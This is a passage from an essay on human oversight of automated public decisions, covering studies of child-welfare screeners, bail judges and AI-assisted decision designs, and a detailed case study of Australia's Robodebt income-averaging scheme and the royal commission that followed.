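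Reviewers are most useful when they know something the system doesn't. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers who answer calls about possible child abuse see a risk score for each family. Because of a technical fault, some of the scores they saw were once wrong. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that the workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, though nobody had told them about the fault. They had heard the call and could look up the family's records. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) estimated that if the county had simply followed the tool, the gap between its investigation rates for Black and white families would have been 20 percentage points. With the workers deciding, the gap was 9 points. This shows that the workers weren't just approving scores, though it doesn't show which decisions were right.

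Results from bail courts are mixed. Most judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. In the randomised trial of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin, the recommendations didn't make the judge's decisions significantly more accurate, and following the recommendations alone would generally have been less accurate than leaving the decision to the judge. The two studies used different tools and different ways of estimating what jailed defendants would have done. A county can't assume its own judges and tool will resemble those in either study.

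Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that people accepted fewer of an AI's wrong suggestions if they had to decide for themselves first, or had to wait for the suggestion. People also liked these designs least, so an agency that asks its staff which design they prefer may choose the wrong one. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a study of parole decisions, claims that explaining a system's fairness to the person using it leads to fairer decisions. Fairer decisions aren't necessarily more accurate, so an agency would need to measure both fairness and accuracy.

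### Robodebt

In 2016 the Australian government began using an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments it believed people shouldn't have received. The scheme used no machine learning, and anyone could have done its arithmetic by hand.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The tax office had records only of what people earned over a year or another long period. The system compared these with the benefits department's records, and if they didn't match, it sent the person a letter asking her to explain the difference. If she didn't reply, or couldn't find payslips that might be several years old, the system spread her annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt from that.

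Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income for the 13 fortnights she was on benefits. The system would average her annual income of A$26,000 to A$1,000 a fortnight and apply that figure to the fortnights she was on benefits. If her benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the system would calculate an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in all, even though she owed nothing.

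Before the scheme, staff examined discrepancies in about 20,000 cases a year and could ask employers for the missing figures. The automated scheme started as many as 20,000 cases a week and left people to prove that they didn't owe the money. Staff still answered phones and handled complaints, and private companies collected debts. Some staff objected, including Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who warned her superiors in early 2017 that the scheme was treating people unfairly, but the scheme continued.

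People also reviewed decisions on appeal. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the appeals tribunal, ruled that an average couldn't prove a debt. The department neither appealed nor changed the scheme. The tribunal didn't publish rulings at this level, so most people with similar debts never heard about them. The government stopped relying on averages only in November 2019, when it conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato was unlawful. By then it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from more than 430,000 people. The mothers of two young men who had killed themselves told a royal commission about the debts their sons had faced.

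The commission, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in 2023 that the scheme had been "neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned as early as 2014 that averaging didn't fit the law, but the proposal that went to the cabinet left this out. Holmes found that Scott Morrison, the minister who presented the proposal and later became prime minister, had allowed the cabinet to be misled, which he denies. In 2024 a separate inquiry found that twelve current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. The government repaid the money and agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million. Taxpayers paid for this, and the officials have suffered mainly in their careers and reputations.

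If a decision counts as a person's own only when she has the authority, information, time and competence to make it, nobody decided most of these debts. No official looked at the student's file and concluded that she owed A$5,850. Australian law can treat a computer program's decision as the department head's. That settles who is legally responsible, but it doesn't mean the department head considered the case. Carney met the conditions in the appeals he heard, but he had no power over the rule that kept producing debts.

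The rule was a human decision by any standard. Ministers and senior officials had the authority to reject it, lawyers to advise them and years to think about it. Putting a person at the last stage would not have been enough to fix the scheme. In its first year staff applied averages by hand, and those debts had no better legal basis. An official with 72 seconds and instructions to accept the average would have approved the student's debt.

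Holmes recommended that when the government automates decisions, it should tell people so in plain language, give them a clear way to seek review, and let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms. She also suggested a body to audit automated decisions. None of this requires a person to make each decision, but an outside expert who saw the averaging rule in 2016 could have found the mistake by working through the student's case for a few minutes.
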